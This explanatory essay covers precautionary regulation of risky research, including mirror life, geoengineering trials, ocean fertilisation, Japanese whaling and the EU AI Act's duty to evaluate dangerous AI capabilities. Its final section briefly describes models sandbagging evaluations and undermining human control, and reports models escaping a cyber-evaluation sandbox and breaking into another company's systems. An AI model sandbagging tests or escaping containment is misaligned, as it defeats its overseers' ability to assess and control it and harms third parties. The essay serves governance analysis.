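A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror version could make mirror proteins far faster than chemists can, which would help drug discovery, but it could also bring a mirror cell closer. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016. The *Science* article does not name the ribosome among the components to prevent, but some scientists now regard it as a red line, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Fady told Ireland that he would rather nobody made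 mirror ribosomes, but that he could accept them if nobody ever put one into an organism or a synthetic cell.

Scientists also disagreed about this at a US workshop in September 2025, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Andrew Ellington suggested that the ribosome might be a red line, while Joel Schneider said that significant technical hurdles may remain between a mirror ribosome and an organism that can copy itself.

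Zhu proposes rules that change as knowledge accumulates, rather than an early ban. The first ordinary self-replicating cell assembled from biological parts would serve as a checkpoint. He thinks governments would still have time to legislate after that, since a mirror cell would be much harder to make. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report from the research institute RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reply that this kind of adaptive governance offers little protection here. They argue that there are few reliable warning signs and that containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

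Zhu's checkpoint is at least a recognisable warning sign, provided the laboratory publishes. It fails if somebody finds a route to a mirror cell that bypasses it. Adamala and colleagues consider other routes plausible, whereas Zhu sees insufficient evidence that they would work. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and nobody knows how many years the checkpoint would leave. But governments could prohibit the creation of mirror organisms now, since Zhu does not want to create dangerous ones anyway, and use his checkpoint to decide when to tighten the rules for earlier steps.

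### Meetings, moratoria and funding bans

Scientists discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, then in Manchester and Washington that September, and in Singapore on 28 September 2026. An appeal at a 2025 conference marking the legacy of Asilomar asked that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The synthetic biologist John Glass told Nature that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be bad, according to Smithsonian magazine.

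International bodies have mostly accepted the distinction between molecules and organisms. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. WHO concluded in February 2026 that mirror life offers few foreseeable benefits and that these can be achieved without it. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating organisms as extraordinarily high, and proposes a global forum to define red lines. The US National Academies have not taken a position, but they published the views of individual participants in their workshop, several of whom wanted more evidence before settling on any measures.

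Some American funders have said they will not support work aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public research funder has gone less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to Ireland. The US government's policy of July 2026 banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

None of this binds private companies or laboratories in countries without such rules. At the Washington workshop, Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, noted that UNESCO's proposed moratorium has no enforcement mechanism. A national ban can also do harm if other governments suspect that it hides a secret programme. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, and to commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so.

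That commitment is easier to keep than most promises of restraint. Giving up a useful weapon while a rival builds one weakens a state, but a mirror bacterium that spread across the world would also threaten the country that made it. This argument will not persuade a government that doubts the danger or believes it could control the organism, and Kalra and colleagues expect that some might. For now, funding bans have some effect because the work is difficult and expensive, and few laboratories could attempt it without large grants. The bans will have less effect if the work gets cheaper, so countries that want a binding agreement have a reason to start negotiating before that happens.

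### Why a full block is easier to justify here

A ban on creating mirror bacteria is more proportionate than the halts in flu research and malaria control. It is clearly suitable, because the danger arises only if someone builds the organism. Stopping flu experiments may prevent a laboratory accident, but it does not stop flu viruses from evolving.

There is also a good case that the ban is necessary. The milder alternative would be to license one or two excellent laboratories to work with weakened strains. That might make an accident unlikely, but it would not stop others from copying the method without the safeguards. Burkina Faso, by contrast, had milder options that would have worked.

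Banning mirror cells gives up very little, because chemists can make mirror molecules without them. By contrast, a country that rejects gene drives may give up a way to prevent malaria deaths.

Some invented numbers show how much the small benefit matters. Suppose that a harmless mirror bacterium would be worth 1, that a dangerous one would cost 1,000,000 if it escaped, and that the chance of its being dangerous is 8%. The only way to be sure is to build one and test it. Even a perfect test is worth only 0.92 × 1 = 0.92, because all it can do is let people enjoy the benefit if the organism turns out to be safe. If the laboratory lets the bacterium escape with probability *q*, the expected loss is

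0.08 × 1,000,000 × *q* = 80,000*q*,

so the test is worth running only if *q* is below about 1 in 87,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate for accidental infections was about 1 in 500 per laboratory per year. An infection is not the same as an escape into the environment, but a laboratory would need a far better record than that to meet the limit. Experiments on single mirror molecules avoid this part of the risk altogether, since the molecules cannot multiply.

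The ban also meets Gardiner's condition that the cautious option must have a tolerable worst outcome. If nobody builds a mirror bacterium, the worst outcome is the loss of some speculative uses. A worse outcome is possible if someone builds one in secret and everyone else is unprepared. But research on detection and countermeasures can go ahead without the organism, and having a specimen would not solve the problem of treating whole ecosystems.

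The same reasoning gives much less support to a ban on mirror ribosomes. A ribosome alone cannot spread as an organism could, and it might speed up drug discovery. Fady's condition, that nobody puts one into a cell, is less restrictive than a ban, although a published method would also help anyone who ignored the condition. If governments prefer a moratorium, they should say what would end it. Charo told the workshop that a moratorium without such criteria is really a call for prohibition, and cited a 2015 summit on human genome editing whose organisers wanted a halt until there was a "societal consensus", which they never defined.

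Studies of how immune systems respond to mirror molecules are probably more useful for deciding whether to fund work on a mirror ribosome than for deciding whether to allow mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria offer so little that few results would persuade a careful government to allow them. But a funder could reasonably support the ribosome work if there were good evidence that immune systems cope well with mirror molecules, and refuse if there were evidence that they do not.

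## Climate experiments, and treaties that exempt research

Mirror bacteria can harm people only if somebody builds them, but global warming will continue whether or not scientists research ways to cool the planet.

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification, means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spray fine particles about as high as large volcanic eruptions send them. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and cooled the world by up to 0.5 °C for about a year and a half, according to the European Parliament briefing *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026). Injection could probably cool the planet by up to 1 °C, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a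 year. It would not remove carbon dioxide or stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and it could change rainfall. The particles last only one to three years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the injections stopped, temperatures would rise rapidly over the next decade or two, an effect called termination shock. A second method, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds to make them whiter.

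### Two small tests that never ran

In 2011 a group of British universities planned an outdoor test as part of a project called SPICE. They would float a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose, to see whether a much longer hose might one day carry particles. Campaigners objected that this was a first step towards deployment, and the research council funding the test postponed it. Matthew Watson, who led the project, cancelled the test in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a conflict of interest created by a patent application from people connected with the project. The laboratory work and modelling continued.

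SCoPEx, a Harvard project, would have released up to two kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measured what the particles did. In 2021 the team planned a first flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and environmental groups opposed it. The project's advisory committee advised the team to consult the Swedish public first, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

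A few months later the city council of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no measurable risk to health.

If physical danger were the only concern, all three decisions would be plainly disproportionate. But most opponents worried about where the research would lead, and making a test smaller does little to address that.

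### What ARIA allows

Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is now trying again with £56.8 million and 22 research teams. Its programme director, Mark Symes, argues that remaining ignorant is riskier than well-governed research. In *Exploring Options for Actively Cooling the Earth*, Symes (2024) worries that governments might discover in 2040 or 2050 that they have cut emissions too slowly, and then hurry to deploy a technique that nobody understands.

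ARIA's technical rules are a form of the necessity test. A team may experiment outdoors only if it has already done modelling and indoor tests, and only to answer a critical question that those methods can't. It may not release toxic materials. The experiment's effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible.

Symes also suggests limiting tests to about 10 kilometres across. British weather systems are roughly 1,000 kilometres wide, and studies with weather models suggest that even very large disturbances at a scale of 10 kilometres have no significant effect on them. An ordinary ship's exhaust can brighten a trail of cloud about 10 kilometres wide for several hours. Symes expects the first tests to be much smaller, perhaps a few hundred metres across for cloud brightening.

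An oversight committee of outside experts reviews each plan. It considers whether the experiment is scientifically valuable, whether the design minimises risk, whether local people have helped to shape it, and how it might affect wider society. ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025) allows the committee to refuse a plan on first submission, but only to advise after a resubmission. It gives the final decision to ARIA's chief executive, who must publish the committee's letter and explain any disagreement with it. This is more open than the American review of virus research, although ARIA still chooses the committee's first members, pays them and can overrule them.

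By September 2026 only one of the five planned experiments had taken place, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*:

- In northern Canada, a team began pumping seawater onto Arctic ice in January 2026 to see whether thicker ice lasts longer. It started with 0.1 square kilometres and may go up to one.
- A team with three possible British sites hopes to put an electric charge on a patch of fog the size of a tennis court in the winter of 2027/28.
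- Another British team would spray seawater for five to ten minutes at a time, but not before 2028.
- An Australian team is preparing to continue earlier cloud-brightening work over the Great Barrier Reef.
- A glider would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a closed container and bring them all back.

The last experiment shows a drawback of the 24-hour rule. Particles released into the stratosphere would stay there far longer than a day and nobody could collect them, so the rule excludes open-air tests of the method that is closest to being usable. Small tests of any method are also better at ruling it out than at showing that it is safe. A test could show that sea spray fails to brighten a cloud, but a successful test would not show what brightening clouds for decades would do to the monsoon. Mary Church, a campaigner at the Center for International Environmental Law,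 concludes that nobody can test the effects without large, prolonged deployment (Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*). Erbach acknowledges in the briefing that she may be right.

ARIA answers that it would count ruling out every method as a success. That is a good reason to run the tests, but the programme's aims are slightly less neutral than this suggests. Symes writes that the experiments "are not meant to be stepping stones to deployment", but he also counts finding methods that deserve further development as a success. Under his 2024 plan, ARIA would not by default have let teams file patents on their work. The current pledge lets them do so as long as anyone can use the inventions for research without paying. A patent application helped to end SPICE, so ARIA would have been wiser to keep the stricter rule.

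### Bans in American states

Several American states have taken the opposite approach. Legislators in 38 states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering or weather modification since 2023, and three states have adopted bans, according to a University of Houston report summarised by Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026). Tennessee passed the first ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Tennessee's law prohibits releasing substances into the air to affect the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. It makes no exception for research, so it would cover a ten-minute spray of seawater meant to brighten a cloud.

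Much of the support for these bills comes from people who believe that the trails behind aircraft come from a secret spraying programme. Wyoming Public Media's *‘Chemtrail’ legislation ban is nixed, but cloud seeding approval moves forward* (2026) reports that a Wyoming bill to stop these "chemtrails" failed by 24 votes to 38. The bill would have given the state's environment department $500,000 to hire staff and find out who was responsible. The European Commission's rule against invoking precaution on a bare suspicion is meant for cases like this.

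Legislators could defend a ban without believing in chemtrails, as a way to stop private companies from releasing particles without permission. Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, has released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sold the results as "cooling credits". After launches over Mexico, the Mexican government announced its own ban, as LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports. But a permit requirement would also stop unapproved releases, and it would let a state allow an experiment with a good case. The Houston report and the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) both recommend permits for this reason, and the latter welcomes signs that Alaska is moving away from a ban. A total ban on research therefore fails the necessity test unless the state will accept no risk.

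### When the harm is political

Davies and Vinders have written the fullest account of how European law should treat these worries. They set aside physical danger, because researchers can keep experiments small enough to have no significant effect beyond the site, and identify three political dangers. The first is the slippery slope from research to use. The second is moral hazard: if people believe that technology will solve climate change, they may put less effort into cutting emissions. The third is conflict. Other governments might see a country that was close to controlling the global temperature as a threat, even if it never used the technique, much as they would if it were developing a weapon.

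In each case the harm comes from how people respond to the research. Davies and Vinders compare objecting to research on these grounds to rejecting a new treatment for lung cancer for fear that smokers will stop trying to quit. They say that such an argument wouldn't be ridiculous, but that people rarely make it about medicine.

Davies and Vinders still think the precautionary principle can cover political risks. The EU's treaties apply the principle to environmental policy as a whole, and a decision can't be well informed if it leaves out some of the causes of harm. European courts do not accept purely hypothetical fears as grounds for precaution, but Davies and Vinders take this to mean that a danger must be plausible. They think all three dangers are plausible, and so is the danger of being unprepared for a climate emergency.

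Proportionality then requires the authority to look for the least restrictive response. Governments could run campaigns that present geoengineering as a partial, emergency measure. They could also keep their legal emissions targets separate from anything geoengineering might achieve, and negotiate international rules while the research goes on.

Davies and Vinders offer no evidence that an information campaign would prevent moral hazard as well as a ban on research would, which weakens this part of the argument. But nobody has shown that research makes governments cut emissions less. A court would probably have to leave the question to politicians.

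Limits on scale, such as ARIA's, protect the local environment but provide no direct protection against moral hazard. According to Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research*, the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, recognises in its 2024 ethical framework that modelling and laboratory work can carry much the same political risks as outdoor tests. If moral hazard is the main worry, an optimistic computer model that gets a lot of press could do more harm than 150 litres of water over Norfolk.

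### Precaution on both sides

Precaution is usually based on the assumption that leaving things as they are is safe. Davies and Vinders argue that this is untrue of the climate, since a world without geoengineering may become extremely dangerous. Cutting emissions is the safest course if it happens, but Europe cannot make other countries do it. The precautionary principle therefore does not favour either side. In their view, it requires a procedure in which the authority, before deciding, surveys as completely as it can what experts know about the risks of researching and not researching, and of deploying and not deploying.

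Davies and Vinders use this standard to criticise three reports written for the European Commission in 2024. The Commission's chief scientific advisers invoked precaution but applied it only to the dangers of solar geoengineering. Davies and Vinders argue that the advisers confused whether a world with low emissions would be safe with how likely the world is to get there. The evidence review behind that advice had the same gap. The third report, by the Commission's ethics group, recommended a temporary moratorium on large experiments. Davies and Vinders do not find this radical, since most people would want theory and small tests to come first. They object that the group never considered whether the delay might make the technique available too late, even though the group acknowledged that a lack of large experiments limits understanding.

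The criticism seems fair, but it may not change much in practice. The duty is procedural, so the ethics group could carry out the full survey and still recommend the same moratorium. A project on responsible research into solar geoengineering paid for the article, and Vinders works for one of the project's partners. This doesn't affect the legal argument, but critics of the research may see it as an example of the momentum they fear.

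Some invented numbers show what such a survey would have to find out. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a climate emergency that would cost 100, and that research would give governments a technique that reduces the cost to 40. Without research, the expected loss is

0.05 × 100 = 5.

With research, the expected loss is 40*p*, where *p* is the chance of an emergency after any effect of the research on emissions. If research doesn't affect emissions, the expected loss falls to 2. Research does more harm than good only if *p* rises above 12.5%, two and a half times the chance without research. But if the technique has only an even chance of working, the average loss from an emergency is 70, and the threshold falls to about 7.1%. A modest weakening of climate policy would then make the research harmful, even before counting side effects or conflict.

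The answer depends mostly on how strongly research affects climate policy, and Davies and Vinders admit that experts are far from agreeing on this. More atmospheric science won't settle that disagreement, so a funder that takes precaution seriously should also pay for studies of how governments and the public respond to the research.

### The case for a non-use agreement

In a 2022 article, Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, and colleagues argued against developing solar geoengineering and called for an international non-use agreement. Governments that joined would not fund development of the technology, allow outdoor experiments on their territory, grant patents on it or deploy it, and they would oppose it as a policy option in international bodies. The agreement would not prohibit climate research as such.

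Biermann and colleagues give three reasons: nobody can fully know the risks in advance, the prospect of a technical solution weakens the will to cut emissions, and the world has no institutions that could govern the technology fairly. The third is the strongest, because stratospheric particles would affect every country, and even with ambitious emission cuts someone might have to keep supplying them for about a century. Poor countries would have to trust a few powerful ones not to change the amount to suit themselves.

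Some of the best support for this worry comes from work that ARIA funded. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that two studies led by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, found that strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive negotiations more than concern for the climate, and that negotiators often overlooked scientific experts. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) likewise sees states and companies increasingly pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage. If governments behave this way, better evidence may improve their decisions less than ARIA hopes.

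Others reply that refusing to do public research does not stop everyone else. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million in October 2025, not much less than ARIA's whole budget. Symes (2026) argues in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, a progress report on the programme, that without independent evidence, someone may deploy these technologies with no real public scrutiny. A non-use agreement would restrain companies in the countries that joined it, but probably not those in the countries most interested in going ahead.

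So far, the history of outdoor tests is also evidence against the slippery-slope argument. Modest opposition stopped SPICE and SCoPEx after their teams had spent years planning them. According to Erbach, solar geoengineering receives less than 0.1% of the money spent on climate research. Private investment is a better reason for concern, because investors expect a return and will press for deployment.

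The two sides disagree most directly about whether a ban should be permanent. Church wants a definitive prohibition, whereas Davies and Vinders argue that under EU law any permanent decision about research or deployment would be "both irrational and unlawful", because precautionary measures must remain open to review. They concede that a provisional ban sends a weaker signal that emissions have to fall. Their view seems right for research, since today's estimates of both dangers could easily be wrong. A long moratorium on deployment is much easier to defend and already has wide support. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Governance of solar radiation modification research* reports that the British government supports responsible research but has no plans to deploy, while the European Parliament wants an EU-wide moratorium on use.

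### Has nobody restricted research on precautionary grounds?

Davies and Vinders claim that nobody has ever tried to restrict research as a precaution. This is wrong as a general statement. European scientists have needed consent for field trials of modified crops for decades under Directive 2001/18, which rests on the precautionary principle. In 1974, biologists halted two kinds of DNA experiment because of a serious harm that nobody had proved, although they did not use the word "precaution".

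Davies and Vinders could answer that the consent rule regulates research without forbidding it and that the 1974 halt was voluntary. Their claim is also more plausible if limited to political harm, since the directive and the halt both dealt with physical harm. Precautionary rules whose main purpose is to stop research from influencing politics are hard to find.

But the clearest counterexample is a 2010 decision on geoengineering. Citing precaution, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to prevent geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, and they exempted only some research.

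### The exemption for small studies

Research exemptions of this kind are common, and the EU's AI Act has one. It is hard to write an exemption that allows useful scientific work but doesn't let others avoid the rules by calling their activities research.

The 2010 decision calls on governments to ensure that no such geoengineering takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and its environmental, social, economic and cultural risks have been properly considered. It exempts small-scale scientific studies if they take place in a "controlled setting" and do not damage the environment of other countries. The studies must also be justified by a need for specific scientific data and undergo a thorough assessment of their possible environmental effects beforehand.

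These are sensible conditions, and the last two resemble ARIA's. But the decision does not define "small-scale" or "controlled setting", so a critic can argue that the open air is never a controlled setting, while a scientist can argue that a patch of fog the size of a tennis court is one. Many tests are too small to affect biodiversity and so would not need the exemption. The decision is not legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. Erbach calls it a "de-facto moratorium", which describes its political weight better than its legal force.

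### Iron in the South Atlantic

The parties had already tried a narrower exemption for ocean fertilisation, in which a ship spreads iron over iron-poor water so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. The algae may then carry the carbon down when they die. In 2008 the parties asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation except for small studies in coastal waters. Limiting studies to coastal waters made little scientific sense, because most iron-poor water is far from land.

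The problem became obvious within months, when the German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town in January 2009 for LOHAFEX, an Indian-German experiment that would fertilise about 300 square kilometres of the South Atlantic. Campaigners said the experiment was neither small nor coastal. Germany's environment ministry, whose minister had chaired the 2008 meeting, wanted it stopped. The research ministry told the scientists to wait while outside institutes assessed the environmental and legal risks. It let them proceed about two weeks later, with the ship already at sea.

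The team twice added two tonnes of iron and watched the patch for 39 days. The algae roughly doubled, but small animals ate much of the growth. The water contained too little silicic acid for diatoms, the glassy-shelled algae most likely to sink, and the team found no increase in carbon sinking to the deep ocean. This result was valuable because it counted against using the technique in large parts of the Southern Ocean, and a strict reading of the coastal exemption would have prevented anyone from obtaining it.

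The German review was quick and used outside experts, but it would have been better to do it before the ship sailed. By the time the assessors reported, a refusal would have wasted an expensive voyage, which put pressure on the ministry to approve the experiment.

Governments had also begun to write better rules under the London Convention and its Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea. In October 2008 they agreed that states should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they adopted a two-stage framework for deciding what qualifies. The first stage tests whether a proposal is really science. Applicants must state their research question, explain why other methods could not answer it, accept peer review and commit to publishing the results. Economic interests may not influence the design, and nobody may make money directly from the experiment.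 Proposals that pass then undergo an environmental assessment covering the site, the likely exposure and effects, and plans for managing the risk.

The framework applies to experiments of any size, although small ones need less paperwork. It improves on the biodiversity exemption because an official can more easily check whether a team has a hypothesis and a plan to publish than whether an experiment counts as "small". The ban on profit also addresses the most likely kind of abuse. In 2012 a company working with a Haida village spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds off western Canada, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. The company described the project as research, but any plan to earn money from the result would have made it fail the framework's first stage.

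The framework's one serious weakness is that it isn't binding. In 2013 the parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the rules binding and allow them to cover other kinds of marine geoengineering, but too few states have ratified it for it to take effect. Until it does, each government decides whether its scientists are doing legitimate research.

### How a court policed an exemption

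The International Court of Justice has judged a government's decision of this kind. Members of the International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, but Article VIII of the whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and decide how many. Japan used this exemption to run large programmes in the Antarctic, and the meat was sold. In 2010 Australia took Japan to court over the second programme, JARPA II.

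In its 2014 judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the International Court of Justice rejected Japan's argument that the government issuing whaling permits should decide whether a programme is for purposes of research. It held that the answer cannot depend on that government's opinion alone. The court declined to define science, and accepted that Japan's programme, JARPA II, could broadly count as scientific research. It then asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims, which included monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling how whale species compete.

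The judges looked at several features of the programme:

- Japan had reasons to kill some whales, since researchers could not easily get certain data in any other way. But it had not seriously studied whether it could kill fewer and rely more on non-lethal methods.
- It planned to take about 850 minke whales a year, roughly twice as many as in the previous programme, although the two had similar aims. It did not adequately explain how it had arrived at the number.
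- It also planned to take 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. In the first seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales in total and no humpbacks, yet it did not revise a research plan that depended on comparing species.
- The minke catch also fell far short of the target, to 103 in one season. Japan said that the smaller samples still gave useful results, which suggested that it had never needed the larger ones.
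- The programme had no end date.
- After the deaths of about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on the programme's catch, which used data from nine whales.
- There was little evidence of cooperation with other research institutions.

The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits did not fall within the exemption. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more under the programme. The convention allows the meat to be sold, so the sales were not decisive, but the judges said that a government may not fund its research by killing more whales than the research requires.

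This is a less demanding test than proportionality. The court asked whether the means fitted the aims that Japan itself had chosen, not whether the knowledge justified killing the whales or whether someone could have designed a better programme. Hisashi Owada, one of the dissenting judges, objected that even this drew the court into scientific questions it was not qualified to answer. The objection would be strong if the case had depended on a dispute between biologists about method, but a judge can see without training in biology that a sample size is unexplained, or that a plan stayed the same after most of its data were not collected.

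A funder or regulator could ask the same questions before an experiment starts, when they would be more useful. Most of the evidence against JARPA II came from years of catches and publications, so it was available only after the whales had been killed. Before the first season, a reviewer could have asked how Japan chose the sample size, what non-lethal methods it had considered and when the programme would end.

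After the judgment stopped JARPA II, Japan designed a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year and resumed the Antarctic hunt in late 2015. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission, stopped whaling in the Antarctic and began hunting whales commercially in its own waters, where it no longer needed a research exemption.

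## Laws that require AI developers to test for dangerous capabilities

The treaties on geoengineering and whaling allow some research as an exception to a restriction. The European Union's AI Act also exempts research, but it requires developers of the most capable AI models to investigate how dangerous those models are. No law required Fouchier or Kawaoka to make bird flu spread through the air, but a company that wants to offer a leading AI model in Europe must find out whether the model could help someone carry out an attack.

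Developers test for dangerous capabilities mainly by running evaluations that check whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into a bank's computers or help a novice make a pathogen.

### How an evaluation works

The details vary, but an evaluation usually has six steps:

1. The evaluators specify a harm, the kind of person or group who might cause it, and the result that would count as a warning sign.
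2. They choose tasks that stand in for the hardest parts of causing the harm. For a cyberattack, the task might be to break into a copy of a vulnerable server. For a biological weapon, it might be to explain why a laboratory procedure failed, since nobody would want to test the real thing.
3. They prepare the model by giving it tools, instructions and time to work, and they often switch off its safeguards.
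4. They let the model attempt the tasks many times inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside.
5. They compare the results with the warning sign they chose, and often with what people can do without the model.
6. If the model crosses the line, its developer adds safeguards and tests whether attackers can get past them, or delays the release.

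The comparison with people matters because an impressive skill is not always dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm than the actor's existing tools do. The same model may pose very different risks when used by a novice, an expert or a government laboratory.

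Safeguards complicate testing because a released model will usually refuse to help with an attack. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but it is little evidence of whether the model has the skill. Users may later find a prompt that gets past the safeguards, or thieves may steal the model and retrain it. Evaluators therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing harmful ones. The AI Central newsletter article *Thinking Outside the Box* describes reducing refusals as standard practice for measuring a model's full ability.

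Removing a model's safeguards makes a test more informative but an escape more dangerous. The polyoma researchers made the opposite trade-off by using weakened bacteria, which made their experiment safer but less informative about hardier strains.

### What a failed attempt proves

If a model completes a harmful task, it can do so at least under the conditions of the test. If it fails, the evaluators have learned much less. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of completing an attack each time it tries, and that evaluators run it 20 times. The chance that every attempt fails is

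0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%,

so the evaluators will probably see no sign of the ability. An attacker who runs the same model 500 times has a chance of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

of succeeding at least once. At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 14%. To rule out a rate above 1%, evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row.

Repeating a test protects only against bad luck. The test can still underestimate a model if the evaluators wrote poor instructions or lacked a tool that somebody builds a month later, a problem known as under-elicitation. A model may also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describe behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing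 in practice. They add that developers increasingly use AI to carry out safety evaluations, so people may struggle to check those evaluations.

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But in a trial where 153 participants did laboratory work, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the whole series of tasks. A developer that ran only the written test might have overestimated the danger.

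A less reliable test also justifies taking less risk to run it. In the earlier regulator example, a test that caught 75% of dangerous technologies was worth running if the chance of an accident was below 0.6%. If the test catches only half of them, its value falls from 6 to 4 and the limit falls to 0.4%. Sandbagging therefore weakens the case for testing as well as the test itself, particularly since a model able to deceive its evaluators may also be better at getting out of a sandbox.

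### The European duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to reduce the risks they find. A model has systemic risk if its most advanced capabilities could do serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained using more than 10²⁵ calculations.

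The duty took effect in August 2025. The European Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 55 does not define a good evaluation, but developers can find guidance in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Signing is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires developers that don't sign to show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

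The Code invokes both principles. Signatories recognise the precautionary principle as important, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". They also accept that scrutiny should be "proportionate to the systemic risks" at each point in a model's life. The Code draws only one consequence directly from precaution, and it is modest: developers should consider current trends as well as what models do today when they identify risks.

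Other parts of the Code apply the more demanding kind of precaution without naming it. Before testing, a developer must decide how much risk is acceptable and add a safety margin for possible errors, including under-elicitation. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must justify that finding to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread group wanted. But the developer also proposes the level of acceptable risk, and a developer that sets it high can pass easily. The rule still makes testing more valuable, because the decision to continue depends on the results.

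Proportionality mostly reduces the work developers must do. They need not repeat assessments that are still valid, and they can skip outside evaluation of a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. Small companies can comply in simpler ways. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

Those companies must test for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would, and they should have access to the helpful-only version if one exists. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer must normally also bring in qualified outsiders, and must give the AI Office at least five random samples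 from each relevant test.

The Code is much less specific about containment. Its security measures include "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation", but their stated purpose is to stop a model from copying itself out of the company, and developers may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose. The Code does not specify whether a sandbox may have any route to the internet, or how strong it must be when the model inside has had its safeguards removed. It also calls for tests to match the tools that a model will have in real use, which gives evaluators a reason to connect the model to more tools.

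The Code's most serious weakness as a rule about risk research is that it gives AI developers precise instructions on how hard to push a model in testing, but only general ones on protecting everyone else while they do it. NIH's 1976 guidelines for biologists were sometimes too strict, but they at least specified the containment each experiment needed. The Code's lack of detail on protection became harder to excuse in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into another company's systems.

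### Does the AI Act cover a model built only for research?

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to *Recital 25*, the exemptions are meant to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

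Under the EU AI Act, a developer must have test results by the time it releases a model, but Article 2(8) exempts testing done before release, which is when much of it happens. European law therefore regulates whether a developer tested its model more than how it ran the tests. Companies that sign the Code of Practice accept some duties during development, but those duties may never apply to a model that is not put on the market or into service.

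Model organisms are the harder case. Researchers deliberately train these models to show a harmful trait, such as deceiving users, so that they can study it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research, suggests that model organisms count as scientific research under Article 2(6). The Act does not define scientific research, so the memorandum draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at developing a product. Researchers usually study model organisms on a small scale and not to improve a product, so this work seems to fit REACH's description of scientific research.

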